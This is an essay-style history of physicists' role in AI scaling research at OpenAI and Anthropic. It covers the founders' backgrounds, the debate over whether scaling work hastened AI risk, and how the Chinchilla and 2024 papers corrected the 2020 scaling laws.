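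He linked the team's purpose to its many physicists. He said that most machine-learning research aims to beat the best existing score, whereas "physicists just want to understand things". This generalisation is flattering, and his own account weakens it, since he said that Clarity, the group that studied the insides of neural networks, also sought rigour and understanding. By then the team was mostly looking for research engineers, who he said often came from software or computer science. He recommended the Fellows programme to people with doctorates in other subjects.

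Interest in safety also drew people to OpenAI. Hernandez told Koehler, who was interviewing him for the careers podcast *80,000 Hours*, that Henighan had become excited about applying to OpenAI after listening to an episode. The podcast covers AI risk at length. Hernandez had been a data scientist at Twitch, a video-streaming company, and then helped Open Philanthropy with forecasting. He had no job description at OpenAI. He got to know someone there, who became his manager.

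### Better models for safety experiments

Researchers who wanted to teach AI systems human values had another reason to care about scale. In their early experiments, people compared clips of simulated robots, and the next step was language. Daniel Ziegler, an engineer on OpenAI's safety team, said in *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) that the team was building systems that could speak, and perhaps take feedback in ordinary language, and was trying to scale them up towards real tasks. He also said that a powerful system would have to understand quite a lot about human values to act safely.

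A safety researcher therefore needs models that handle language well, because a person cannot usefully correct a system that cannot follow the correction. Ziegler did not say this explicitly, but he described much the same approach: a safety team that tried to stay at the cutting edge and apply the field's advances to its own problems. By 2020 he had co-authored the GPT-3 paper and, according to Henighan and colleagues, was one of six people who built and maintained OpenAI's code for training large Transformers.

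His career is a good example of how closely safety work had become mixed with work to make AI more capable, and each side of the resulting dispute can use it to support its case.

### Did the work speed up the danger?

If very capable AI is risky and safety research needs time, then anything that brings such AI closer does harm. Koehler raised a version of this objection with Hernandez when they discussed whether people concerned about AI risk should work on AI chips. She said better chips would let developers use more compute sooner and leave less time to make AI safe. The objection applies even more directly to the scaling laws, which developers can use to allocate compute well.

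Hernandez replied that the same reasoning would count against most AI research. He thought this might show the reasoning was absurd, but he was not sure. He also said that a world able to coordinate a slowdown sounded "amazing" but was so far away that he generally left it out of his thinking. He added that any path to a large impact carries risks.

Neither reply is very strong. An argument that counts against a great deal of research may still be correct, and a laboratory can keep its own results private without worldwide coordination. Hernandez was answering a question about chips on the spot, so he may have had a better answer about scaling laws. His view that safety and capability are hard to separate supports the objection as much as it answers it.

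There is good evidence that the work helped OpenAI build more capable systems. Brown and colleagues followed the scaling laws when they decided how to train a model ten times larger than any comparable one before it. The measurements also reached people with money to spend. Hernandez said that OpenAI wrote its blog posts for every kind of decision-maker, including chief executives. In the 2018 post, OpenAI wrote that more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance and that absolute limits on spending were far away. One reader recalled in *On AI and Compute* that he or she at first took the post as evidence that powerful AI was closer than people thought. Executives might have drawn the same conclusion and bought more chips.

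It is much harder to judge how much sooner capable systems arrived because of the scaling laws. The growth in compute began in 2012, before OpenAI existed. Baidu's engineers had published their own power laws in 2017 and advised developers on how to use them. Other companies were already building models with over ten billion parameters by early 2020. This suggests that somebody would have trained a model like GPT-3 anyway, perhaps within a year or two. But GPT-3 was ten times larger than the largest of those models, and the scaling laws gave OpenAI a reason to make that jump in one step. No one appears to have measured the effect, which would be difficult because we can't observe what would have happened without the scaling laws.

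The benefits to safety are just as hard to measure. Foresight's work gave policymakers a simple picture of how fast training was growing, and the larger models gave safety researchers better systems to experiment on. Whether these benefits were worth a possible loss of time depends mostly on how soon someone else would have done the same work. Amodei and several of his colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 to found Anthropic, where they continued to bet that safety researchers should work on the most capable models.

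## Physicists among Anthropic's founders and staff, from 2021

Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 with six colleagues, and early in 2021 they founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) attributes the split to disagreements over AI safety. Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and Anthropic's president, described it more gently in a Stanford interview that McDowell (2026) published, saying the group was running towards something rather than away from it.

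In a conversation among the founders that Anthropic released, one of them recalled arguing for a long time for a non-profit that would do only safety research, before giving in to practical constraints. One obvious constraint was money. Anjney Midha, a venture capitalist whom Amodei called at the time, remembers offering to find $500,000 and then learning that Amodei meant $500 million (Amodei and Midha).

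The founders later gave much the same reasons for studying scale as the safety group had given at the time. They wanted forecasts that would make other people take safety seriously, and models capable enough to learn properly from human feedback.

### Who the founders were

Most of the information on training in the table comes from Mint's *The seven Anthropic founders who are about to become multibillionaires*. Clark's positions at OpenAI come from Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026). Brown's degree comes from NeuronFeed's *Tom Brown*, a short entry on a profile site and a weaker source.

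| Founder | Training | Work at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Physics, then a Princeton doctorate on neural circuits | Vice president of research |
| Daniela Amodei | Literature, University of California, Santa Cruz | Vice president of safety and policy |
| Jared Kaplan | Physics and mathematics at Stanford, physics doctorate at Harvard | Research consultant; scaling laws, GPT-3 and the programming system Codex |
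| Sam McCandlish | Mathematics and physics at Brandeis, physics doctorate at Stanford | Fellow, then researcher; batch size and scaling laws |
| Tom Brown | Master's degree from MIT in computer science and brain and cognitive sciences | Lead engineer on GPT-3 |
| Jack Clark | Arts degree, then technology journalism | Communications, then policy director |
| Chris Olah | Left college without a degree | Research on the inner workings of neural networks |

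In the September 2023 interview, Midha told Amodei that "4 out of the first 7 cofounders had physics backgrounds". Amodei did not dispute the figure, but said only that "several" founders were physicists. The table lists three: Amodei, Kaplan and McCandlish. Mint also counts three doctorates among the seven, held by the same three people. None of the other four appears to have studied physics, even as an undergraduate. Midha may have been thinking of an early employee or misremembered. If the table is wrong, the mistake is most likely in Brown's entry, since his subject comes from a single profile.

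Amodei is a borderline case, since the Hertz Foundation's *Dario Amodei* lists his field as "Biophysics, Physics". A strict count that left him out would be two of seven.

The count of seven founders is also open to question. World Journal's *Anthropic 8天王 主導AI與金山未來*, relaying the San Francisco Chronicle, describes Benjamin Mann as an eighth founder whom people tend to overlook. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) calls Mann a co-founder but also says there were seven co-founders. Mann worked on GPT-3 after several years as a software engineer, and his degree is in computer science (The Org's *Benjamin Mann*). If he is included, three of the eight founders were physicists. Physicists were therefore a large minority of the founders, whereas Midha's figure would have made them a majority.

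Nobody has published a comparable list for the early staff. Daniela Amodei said that a number of people soon followed the founders from OpenAI, but she did not name them. Her brother said that Anthropic had hired "a number" of physicists, but he did not name them or say what share of the staff they made up.

### Amodei's case for hiring physicists

Midha asked Amodei what about physicists' training had so convinced him. Amodei's answer was mostly about the state of AI as a field rather than about physics. He said that in some fields, such as biology, researchers have accumulated so much knowledge that a newcomer needs years to catch up, and hardly anyone does Nobel-winning work after six months. AI was still fairly young and moving fast. In such a field, he said, "really talented generalists can often outperform" people with long experience, because so much of what the experienced people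 know is being overturned. Knowing a lot beforehand may even be a disadvantage.

After Princeton, he worked at Stanford's medical school, where he used mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their weight, to study proteins and look for markers of cancer.

He mentioned physics only at the end of his answer, saying that because several of the founders were physicists, they knew of at least one pool of people with a lot of raw talent and little or no experience in AI. He said Anthropic had hired from it with generally good results, and that "we have statistics on it. It works."

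This is an argument about which people study physics. Kaplan and Hernandez had argued instead that physics gives people useful habits, such as looking for the largest trend first or wanting to understand a system more than to beat a score. If physics mainly attracts able people, an employer should do as well by hiring mathematicians or anyone else who has come through a hard selection, but if it teaches useful habits, a physicist should do better than an equally able person who has not learned them.

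Amodei returned to the subject in an interview with Lex Fridman in late 2024. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he said that Anthropic had hired many physicists from the start and still did, and that "theoretical physicists can learn things really fast". He was explaining why he would prefer a hundred excellent people to a thousand of whom two hundred were excellent, because colleagues who trust each other's ability need fewer rules. He then added that Anthropic had also hired many senior people, some of them from competing AI companies. By then it had nearly a thousand employees and could use both sorts, but its recruiting from competitors suggests that it did not consider experience a serious handicap.

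Fridman then asked what makes a great AI researcher, and Amodei named open-mindedness. He said that when he worked on speech recognition, he saw the same data as everyone else and was no better at programming or having ideas than the hundreds of people around him. He was just willing to ask what would happen if a network of 30 million parameters had 50 million, and to plot the results. "Anyone could have done this," he said, if someone had told them it was important. He thought such willingness often comes from being new to a field.

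On this account, physicists' main advantage was that they came from outside machine learning. But the account doesn't fit everyone Amodei credits with seeing the importance of scale. He told Fridman that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, may have been the first, and he also mentioned Rich Sutton, one of the pioneers of reinforcement learning. Both are computer scientists, and Sutton had worked on AI for decades, so long experience in the field evidently doesn't prevent someone from reaching the same conclusion.

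Amodei used physics to suggest why larger models keep improving. Electronic components produce a kind of noise whose strength is proportional to one over the frequency, so slow fluctuations are strong and faster ones get steadily weaker. He thought the patterns in language might be spread out similarly, from very common words, through grammar, to the themes of whole paragraphs. A small network learns only the most common patterns, and each increase in size lets it learn some rarer ones. If the supply of rarer patterns tails off smoothly, the improvement will be smooth as well.

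He called this "pure speculation" and said in the same answer that some of his colleagues knew much more physics than he did. He also wrongly attributed the pattern to thermal noise in a resistor, which is equally strong at all ordinary frequencies. The noise he had in mind is a separate effect called flicker noise. The analogy doesn't depend on this detail. He offered it to explain trends that he and his colleagues had already found by training models and plotting the losses.

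### A company of friends

The three physicists' paths to Anthropic were connected. Kaplan told the other founders that he had been in physics for a long time, got bored, and wanted to spend more time with his friends. He was partly joking, but Amodei agreed that he had never made Kaplan a formal pitch. Amodei had kept showing Kaplan results from AI models and pointing out how general they were, until Kaplan was convinced. Kaplan then helped recruit McCandlish.

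The others had known each other for nearly as long. Olah met Amodei and Kaplan, who were both postdocs at the time, when he visited the San Francisco area at 19. Daniela Amodei told her Stanford audience that she had known Kaplan and Olah for about 15 years, that Brown and McCandlish had been roommates, and that she and her brother had managed all the other founders at OpenAI. She also said that Kaplan and McCandlish had worked together at Stanford, but their time there barely overlapped, so any work together would have been brief.

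Kaplan had predicted in 2016 that a company would find its physicists through personal networks, and Anthropic did. There are good reasons to start a company that way, since people who have worked together know who is good, and the founders talked a great deal about trust. But it makes the number of physicists poor evidence about physics. If Amodei had trained as a chemist, the same friendships might have produced a company with three chemists at the top, and he could have given Midha nearly the same answer about chemistry.

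### What the statistics would have to show

Amodei gave no figures to Midha, or to Fridman a year later. He also did not say what Anthropic had measured, which could have been performance reviews, promotions, or how long people stayed. The comparison group matters even more, because "it works" could mean that most of the physicists did well, which would also be true of most other people at a company that hires very selectively.

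Even a proper comparison inside the company could mislead. Suppose an employer scores applicants from 0 to 10 on ability and from 0 to 10 on experience in machine learning, and hires anyone whose total is at least 12. An applicant who scores 7 for experience needs only 5 for ability, while a physicist who scores 2 for experience needs 10. The physicists who are hired will be more able than the other recruits, even if physicists in general are no more able than other applicants. Once they have caught up on experience, they will do better work, and hiring physicists will look like a success in the company's records.

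The records would show the same thing for geneticists or classicists who had passed the same test. They would support giving more weight to ability and less to experience, as Amodei argued about young fields in general, but they would not be evidence for favoring physics in particular. The quick progress of OpenAI's mixed first group of Fellows supports the same conclusion.

Journalists also ask Anthropic's founders how they succeeded, but not the physicists who spent two years in machine learning without producing much, or those whom Anthropic turned down. The Week's *The new Anthropic multibillionaires* reports, citing Forbes, that the company's stock market flotation left each founder with shares worth more than $20 billion. One founder said that after seeing an expert consensus collapse a few times, he had learned to bet against it, and that being right half the time was enough to contribute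 a great deal. That may be true, but many people bet against a consensus and lose, and they are rarely interviewed about their method.

### The founders who were not physicists

Midha recalled Amodei's strong early belief that enough physicists and "a few infrastructure engineers" in one room could outdo bigger and richer teams. The idea depended on infrastructure engineers because they build the systems that let thousands of processors work on one model. The 2020 scaling laws paper had also needed both physicists and infrastructure engineers.

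In the founders' conversation, one of them said he tried to get into AI safety in 2016. He had worked at start-ups but said he wasn't especially good at mathematics. Some of his advisers told him he would have to be extremely good at decision theory. OpenAI told him he could help by doing engineering, and he joined. Another founder remembered that people then thought only researchers could work on AI. Brown went on to be lead engineer on GPT-3. Daniela Amodei, who has a literature degree, managed some of OpenAI's technical teams, including the scaling team. She told the Stanford audience that she certainly could not have trained GPT-2 or GPT-3 herself but could do things the researchers couldn't.

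The founders also discussed whether physicists have a different temperament. Kaplan repeated his view that past disappointments had made AI researchers afraid of ambitious ideas. Another founder said, apparently as a compliment, that physicists "are very arrogant" and so always attempt something grand. A third thought that most academic fields had become risk-averse, with theoretical physics as a possible exception.

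Clark's story suggests that this kind of ambition was not unique to physicists. In 2014, as a journalist, he drew graphs of how image classifiers improved from year to year but could not interest editors in them. In 2015 he tried to persuade Bloomberg to run a story on Nvidia because every AI paper had started to mention GPUs, and his editors thought the idea was mad. When he left journalism for AI the following year, people wrote to tell him he was making the worst mistake of his life. Clark had noticed a trend, believed it and ignored the experts, and Amodei says he did more or less the same.

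Amodei's claim about generalists looks stronger than his claim about physicists. The founders included a journalist, a literature graduate and a man with no degree, who all did well in a field they had not studied at university. But Brown and Mann had studied computer science, and Olah had already worked at Google Brain, so the company never depended on newcomers alone.

### Physicists in the laboratories today

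The physicist founders still run much of Anthropic. Amodei is chief executive, and Kaplan is chief science officer and remains an associate professor at Johns Hopkins. Kaplan helped develop constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against a written set of principles and learns from the judgements. Since October 2024 he has also been the officer in charge of the company's scaling policy, deciding which safety tests and precautions a model needs before release.

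McCandlish was chief technology officer until October 2025, when Rahul Patil, who had led engineering teams for years, arrived from the payments company Stripe and took over the engineering organisation. McCandlish, a physicist, became chief architect, responsible for the technical design of the models, the part of his old job closest to his scaling research. Anthropic had roughly 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, far too many for the founders' degrees to be a good guide to the backgrounds of its staff.

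In October 2026, Christopher Stubbs, an experimental physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that can appoint a majority of the company's board (CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*). Other members include a former chair of the US Federal Reserve and a national security expert, so the trust seems to want eminent people from many fields.

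OpenAI had begun to list physics as a qualification for some jobs. *RE/RS, Scaling Laws (Foundations)* advertised for a research engineer or scientist to develop theories that predict how models behave as they grow. It lists physics, mathematics, statistical machine learning and other fields with rigorous theory and experiment as possible backgrounds, but applicants with a strong record in deep learning research could come from any field. *RE/RS*, a shortened copy on another job site dated 14 March 2025, lists both the background and the research record as requirements, which makes the job look more demanding than the full text does. *Research Engineer/Scientist, Long Context (Foundations)*, for work on models that handle very long passages of text, uses the same sentence about physics.

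The advertisement's mention of physics is a change from 2016, when OpenAI introduced Amodei to the public without mentioning his physics doctorate. The change is limited, because physics is one of three named subjects in an open list, and the advertisement doesn't show who was hired. OpenAI wanted capable programmers who could implement new deep learning algorithms correctly and without supervision, rather than beginners with a fresh perspective, and the job site classed the post as senior or expert. Physicists who met that description would usually have spent some years in machine learning already.

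Dan Roberts is one physicist who moved into AI. He took his doctorate at MIT, held a postdoc at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and wrote a book on the theory of deep learning with Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin. Shortly before he joined OpenAI, where he worked on the reasoning model o1, Sonya Huang of the investment firm Sequoia asked him whether so many former physicists were in AI because of coincidence, herd behaviour, or some special aptitude. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI*, he answers that it is all three.

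He said that physicists leaving universities had followed one another into quantitative finance, and later into data science. Machine learning came next and was more attractive, because it felt like the research they had been trained for and because everybody was excited about it. He admitted that people make fun of physicists for applying their own methods to every problem in other fields, whether or not they suit it.

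Roberts, Amodei and Kaplan all came to AI, or came back to it, as it was starting to work. Roberts took an AI course as an undergraduate, found it full of hand-written rules, and lost interest until he came across statistical machine learning a year or two later. Amodei also looked at AI as a student and found the methods of the time unexciting. World Journal reports that Kaplan, as a student, turned down a chance to work on machine learning with Andrew Ng, who later founded Google Brain and led the Baidu group that Amodei joined. The timing of their moves was sensible, but it means physicists cannot claim to have seen the promise of neural networks before the people already working on them.

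Roberts also made a stronger claim for physicists' skills than Amodei did. He said that physicists move quickly between theory and experiment, proposing a simplified model, testing it and using the results to correct it, and that the same method works for large neural networks because experiments are easy to run. He added that physicists already know much of the mathematics, which differs from that of traditional theoretical computer science. If he is right, physicists have a lasting advantage, whereas Amodei's argument implies that their advantage should shrink as the field matures.

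The comparison with theoretical computer science is fair, but the physicists at OpenAI were also competing with engineers, and Baidu's engineers had run controlled experiments on scale and fitted power laws to the results in 2017. Chemists and experimental psychologists also go back and forth between models and data. Roberts's claim looks most specific to physics in his own research, which uses the methods of statistical physics to work out how a whole network's behaviour follows from its individual parameters. Kaplan, McCandlish and their colleagues hoped for such a theory in 2020, but they had found the scaling laws without one.

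## How later work corrected the scaling laws, from 2022

For about two years, developers followed the 2020 advice to spend most of any extra compute on a bigger model. GPT-3 was one result. Megatron-Turing NLG, one of the very large models that followed, had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens. In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that these models were far too large for the compute used to train them. They concluded that model size and training text should grow about equally as compute increases.

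### Three estimates from 400 models

The DeepMind team trained over 400 Transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then used three methods to estimate the best split of a compute budget between model size and training data.

In the first method, the researchers trained each size of model for four different lengths of time. At each level of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss, then fitted a power law to the sizes of those models. The best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.50.

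In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Plotting loss against model size gave a U-shaped curve for each budget, because a small model has too little capacity and a large one uses up the budget before it has trained on enough text. The lowest points of the curves gave an exponent of 0.49.

For the third estimate, they fitted one formula to the final losses of all these runs:

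loss = E + A / parameters^α + B / tokens^β

E is the lowest loss that even a perfect model could reach. The second term is the loss added by limited model size, and the third is the loss added by limited training. With a fixed compute budget, more parameters mean fewer training tokens. The best model size grows as compute to the power β/(α + β), which is one half if α and β are equal. The team's fit gave an exponent of 0.46.

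All three new estimates are well below the corresponding 2020 figure of 0.73, though they are not fully independent, because the third reuses the runs from the other two.

### What the two rules recommend

Near a billion parameters, about the size of the largest models in the 2020 study, the two rules give similar amounts of training text. The 2022 rule gives about 20 billion tokens, and the 2020 rule gives about 10 billion with very small batches or about 20 billion at the critical batch size. The gap becomes large as compute increases. With 100 times the compute, the 2020 rule makes the model 100^0.73 = 29 times larger and the text 100^0.27 = 3.5 times longer, while the 2022 rule multiplies both by 10.

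| | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 |
| 100 times the compute, 2020 rule | 29 billion | 69 billion | 2.4 |
| 100 times the compute, 2022 rule | 10 billion | 200 billion | 20 |

The ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter became the standard rule of thumb. With GPT-3's compute, it gives a model of about 50 billion parameters, less than a third of GPT-3's size, trained on a trillion tokens, more than three times as many as GPT-3 used.

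### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind tested its result against Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model it had already trained on 300 billion tokens. The three estimates put the best model size for Gopher's compute between 40 and 70 billion parameters, so the team trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
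| 62 varied tasks (BIG-bench) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| Harder reading comprehension (RACE-h) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 74.5% | 77.4% |

Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four of the 57 exam subjects and four of the 62 BIG-bench tasks. It also takes much less compute to run because it is a quarter of the size.

The comparison is imperfect because the team also changed the optimiser (the program that updates the parameters), the vocabulary and the mixture of text. Chinchilla's training text was over four times as long as Gopher's, so it was more likely to include some of the test material. The team therefore gave less weight to plain text-prediction scores. They had only these two comparable runs at large scale. Still, Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and did this much better with the same amount of computation, which is strong evidence that Gopher was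 too big.

### Why the 2020 estimate was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind attributed the difference between their results and OpenAI's mainly to the learning-rate schedule. In nearly all of its 2020 runs, OpenAI had lowered the learning rate over about 130 billion tokens. Partway through such a run, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is higher than if the run had been planned to stop there. Hoffmann and colleagues thought this made short runs look worse than they were. They also pointed out that many of the 2020 models had under 100 million parameters, while most of theirs had over 500 million.

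Two papers in 2024 found that the learning-rate schedule mattered little. One of them, Pearce and Song's *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found that most of the gap between the two laws arose because the 2020 team left the embedding table, which holds most of a small model's parameters, out of the parameter count.

Suppose a developer doubles the width and depth of a very small network. The layers then have eight times as many parameters, but the embedding table only doubles. Because the table holds nearly all of the model's parameters, the total roughly doubles, and by the 2022 rule the training text should double too. Someone who counts only the layers sees a model eight times larger trained on twice the text, and so calculates 16 times the compute. Since 8 is 16^0.75, model size appears to grow as compute to the power 0.75, although the true exponent is 0.5.

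Pearce and Song worked this out algebraically. They also used the DeepMind formula to generate artificial training curves for models of the 2020 sizes. Analysing these curves with the 2020 counting method gave an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. In a small experiment with five models of under five million parameters, they got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embedding table. Changing the learning-rate schedule affected the exponent much less.

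Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, carried out over 900 training runs on two collections of web text, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced the 2020 result and then removed its suspected faults one at a time.

| Change | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
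| 2020 method | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fit the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser to each model size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer of a Transformer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the 2020 models this layer shared its weights with the embedding table, which may be why the team left it out of the compute count as well. Porian and colleagues found that this omission misses about 10% of the compute in their larger models and about 90% in their smallest.

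In the 2020 experiments, every model's learning rate rose during a warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens. Many small models should have finished training before the warm-up ended, but they did badly if they stopped that early, so the best runs for small budgets were longer than necessary. The fixed batch of half a million tokens caused a similar problem, because a small model on a small budget got only a few hundred updates.

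All these faults distort the results for small models most. The 2020 team therefore estimated roughly the right amount of text for its largest models and far too much for its smallest. Its rule gives at least 80 tokens per parameter when extended down to 35 million parameters. Because this ratio starts too high and falls to about the right value at a billion parameters, it is too low for the larger models to which developers applied the rule.

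The table starts above 0.73 because the 2020 team measured 0.88 before adjusting for batch size. Porian and colleagues got 0.72 when they tuned the optimiser but reintroduced the other two faults, so the adjustment seems to have worked about as well as proper tuning.

They also noted that Henighan's study of images, video and mathematics had the same counting and warm-up problems. The agreement across these kinds of data, which surprised his team in 2020, may therefore be partly a result of their method.

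### A fault in the correction

The DeepMind paper also had an error. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tried to repeat DeepMind's third estimate. They did not have the original data, so they recovered data for 240 runs from a published chart, reading model size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its colour.

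The published formula fitted these points poorly. The paper also gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that so narrow a range would take about 600,000 training runs. One of the lead DeepMind authors later explained that the team had averaged the fitting errors over the runs instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped before it reached the best answer. The paper had also rounded one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which noticeably changes a prediction when the formula raises a hundred billion tokens to that power.

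The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model on Chinchilla's scale, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. The new fit gave an exponent of 0.51 and a ratio of about 20, in line with the first two estimates, so the correction strengthened DeepMind's main conclusion. Its formula is:

loss = 1.817 + 482 / parameters^0.348 + 2,085 / tokens^0.366

Putting in the two DeepMind models shows what Gopher lacked:

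| | Cost of limited size | Cost of limited text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

The difference in loss is small, but loss falls so slowly with compute that making up the difference with more compute would cost a lot of money. By this formula, a well-balanced model could have reached Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute. That estimate extrapolates well beyond the models used to fit the formula, the largest of which had 16 billion parameters.

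The best ratio for training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more is still uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues could only place it between 4 and 40. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in the DeepMind paper differ by up to 15% from those a standard formula gives for the same networks. The ratio stayed close to 20 with either count, but it changed much more when they shifted every model's count by a fixed number of parameters, which is roughly what happens when a researcher forgets to count the embedding table.

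### The corrected rule in use

By September 2023, Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, was stating the new rule. He told Midha that if compute grows by a factor of n, data and model size should each grow by the square root of n, and he called this the "basic logic of the scaling laws". He did not mention that the 2020 paper had given a different rule.

Amodei used the rule to argue that AI models would not become much more expensive to use. The cost of running a model depends on its size, and a model trained with 100 times the compute would be only 10 times larger. Faster chips would offset much of that increase. Under the 2020 rule the model would have been 29 times larger, which would have weakened his argument considerably.

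The cost of use is also why many developers now depart from the 2022 ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for reaching the lowest training loss on a fixed training budget. A developer with many users may prefer to train a smaller model on much more text than the rule recommends. This wastes some training compute but saves money every time somebody uses the model.

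### Size and data together

The correction left in place the central claim of 2020, that loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers add parameters, text and compute. Chinchilla is itself a successful forecast. The pure power laws of 2020 held up less well. With a floor in the formula, the part of the loss above the floor falls as roughly the 0.16 to 0.18 power of compute, whereas OpenAI's exponent, with no floor, was 0.057. Pearce and Song showed that the two are roughly compatible over the small models of 2020, where a curve with a floor looks almost like a pure power law.

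Part of the 2020 work has even returned. In the DeepMind formula, the size and text terms are simply added, so extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. In the 2020 joint formula the two interact, so extra text helps a larger model more. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, measured this interaction at Meta on two large sets of training runs and found it across the whole range. They proposed a compromise:

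loss = E + (A / parameters^α + B / tokens^β)^k

With k = 1 this is the DeepMind formula, and any other value of k restores the interaction from 2020. On Meta's own runs, the new formula reduced the average error in predicting models beyond the fitted range from 5.2% to 0.7%. On another group's data the error fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%, though the new formula was clearly better at predictions closer to the fitted range. At the scale of the largest current models, the two formulas give best ratios of text to model size that differ by a factor of 100. Meta's measurements support the new formula, but they come from much smaller models.

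Researchers also still disagree about how to fit such formulas. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) points out that the DeepMind method's grid of 4,500 combinations of starting values is entirely a matter of judgement. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) raises the possibility that the form of the laws is itself an artefact of fits that allow too few alternatives.

### Why the loss follows power laws

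The popular explanation attributes the power law to the data. It assumes that a model has to learn many separate skills, that it learns the most common ones first, and that a skill's frequency falls as the square of its rank, so the hundredth most common skill comes up one ten-thousandth as often as the most common. The share of the text that depends on skills the model hasn't learned is then inversely proportional to the number it has learned. Learning ten times as many skills cuts the remaining loss to about a tenth, which is a power law. Amodei's speculation about rarer and rarer patterns in language was an informal version of this idea.

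Other theories in the same family attribute the exponents to the number of dimensions along which the data vary. Kaplan co-authored two papers of this kind, according to the list in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), so he went on to look for the theory that his 2020 paper lacked. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) accepts that power laws in the data are a natural candidate explanation but doubts that some of the simplified models represent language well.

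Some newer theories explain the scaling laws without assuming power laws in the data. Language models use a function called softmax to turn scores into probabilities. When the probabilities are close to zero or one, changing the scores hardly affects them, so the gradient shrinks and learning slows. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) reports that in toy models, one softmax layer is enough to make the loss fall as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of one-third. That is fairly close to the 0.37 in Epoch AI's fit, but the result is limited to toy models, and the paper describes the origin of the laws as still under debate.

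The two explanations differ on whether developers could make the loss fall faster with scale, which Kaplan called the "holy grail". If the exponents come from the data, better data might do this. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) suggests instead that the exponents are fixed, and that changes to data or network design only move the line up or down. The idea comes from physics, where very different materials can share the same exponents near a phase transition. It would fit Baidu's finding that better designs lowered the line without changing its slope. The paper offers it as a hypothesis, which nobody has yet fully verified.

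Without an agreed theory, researchers can't calculate where the laws stop holding, but they know some cases where the formulas become unreliable. Hoffmann and colleagues saw the best model size begin to depart from a straight line at high compute, and warned that even their rule might recommend models that are too large. They trained every model on less than one pass through their text, so their results do not cover developers who run short of text and must repeat it. The laws predict the loss from training on raw text, and Porian and colleagues warn that the clean patterns may break down when developers train models further for particular tasks.

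### Whether physicists' habits caused the error

Like OpenAI, the DeepMind team fitted power laws, with only one more constant in their joint formula, and extended them from 16 billion parameters to 70 billion. Their forecast was good, which weakens any argument that the 2020 error was to be expected from physicists because they like simple laws and extend them a long way.

Lack of compute is not a good explanation either, because OpenAI had enough to get the right answer from small models. The runs behind the last row of Porian's table used about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for each dataset, and the tuning used another 2 × 10²⁰. Together, they took less than half the compute of the largest single run in the January 2020 study. Porian and colleagues had the advantage of knowing what they were looking for. They also tuned their models for 20 tokens per parameter, which could have biased the result slightly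 towards the 2022 rule, though their own checks suggest that the effect was small.

The decision to leave the embedding out of the parameter count comes closest to a physicist's mistake. It put models of different depths on a single curve, and physicists learn to look for variables that bring scattered measurements together. The choice was reasonable for the law relating loss to size, but it caused problems when the team used the same count to calculate compute, because the last layer also requires computation. Yet the ten authors included the engineers who wrote the training code, and they evidently did not object.

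The fixed warm-up and the single batch size were ordinary decisions in a large experiment. Experimental physicists learn to look for errors that affect some measurements more than others, and the 2020 paper contained a clue to such an error in a chart showing that many of the best runs ended before the warm-up was over or soon after. Nobody on the team seems to have acted on it. They did catch the batch-size problem, because McCandlish and Kaplan had spent 2018 studying it, and their adjustment removed about two-fifths of the error.
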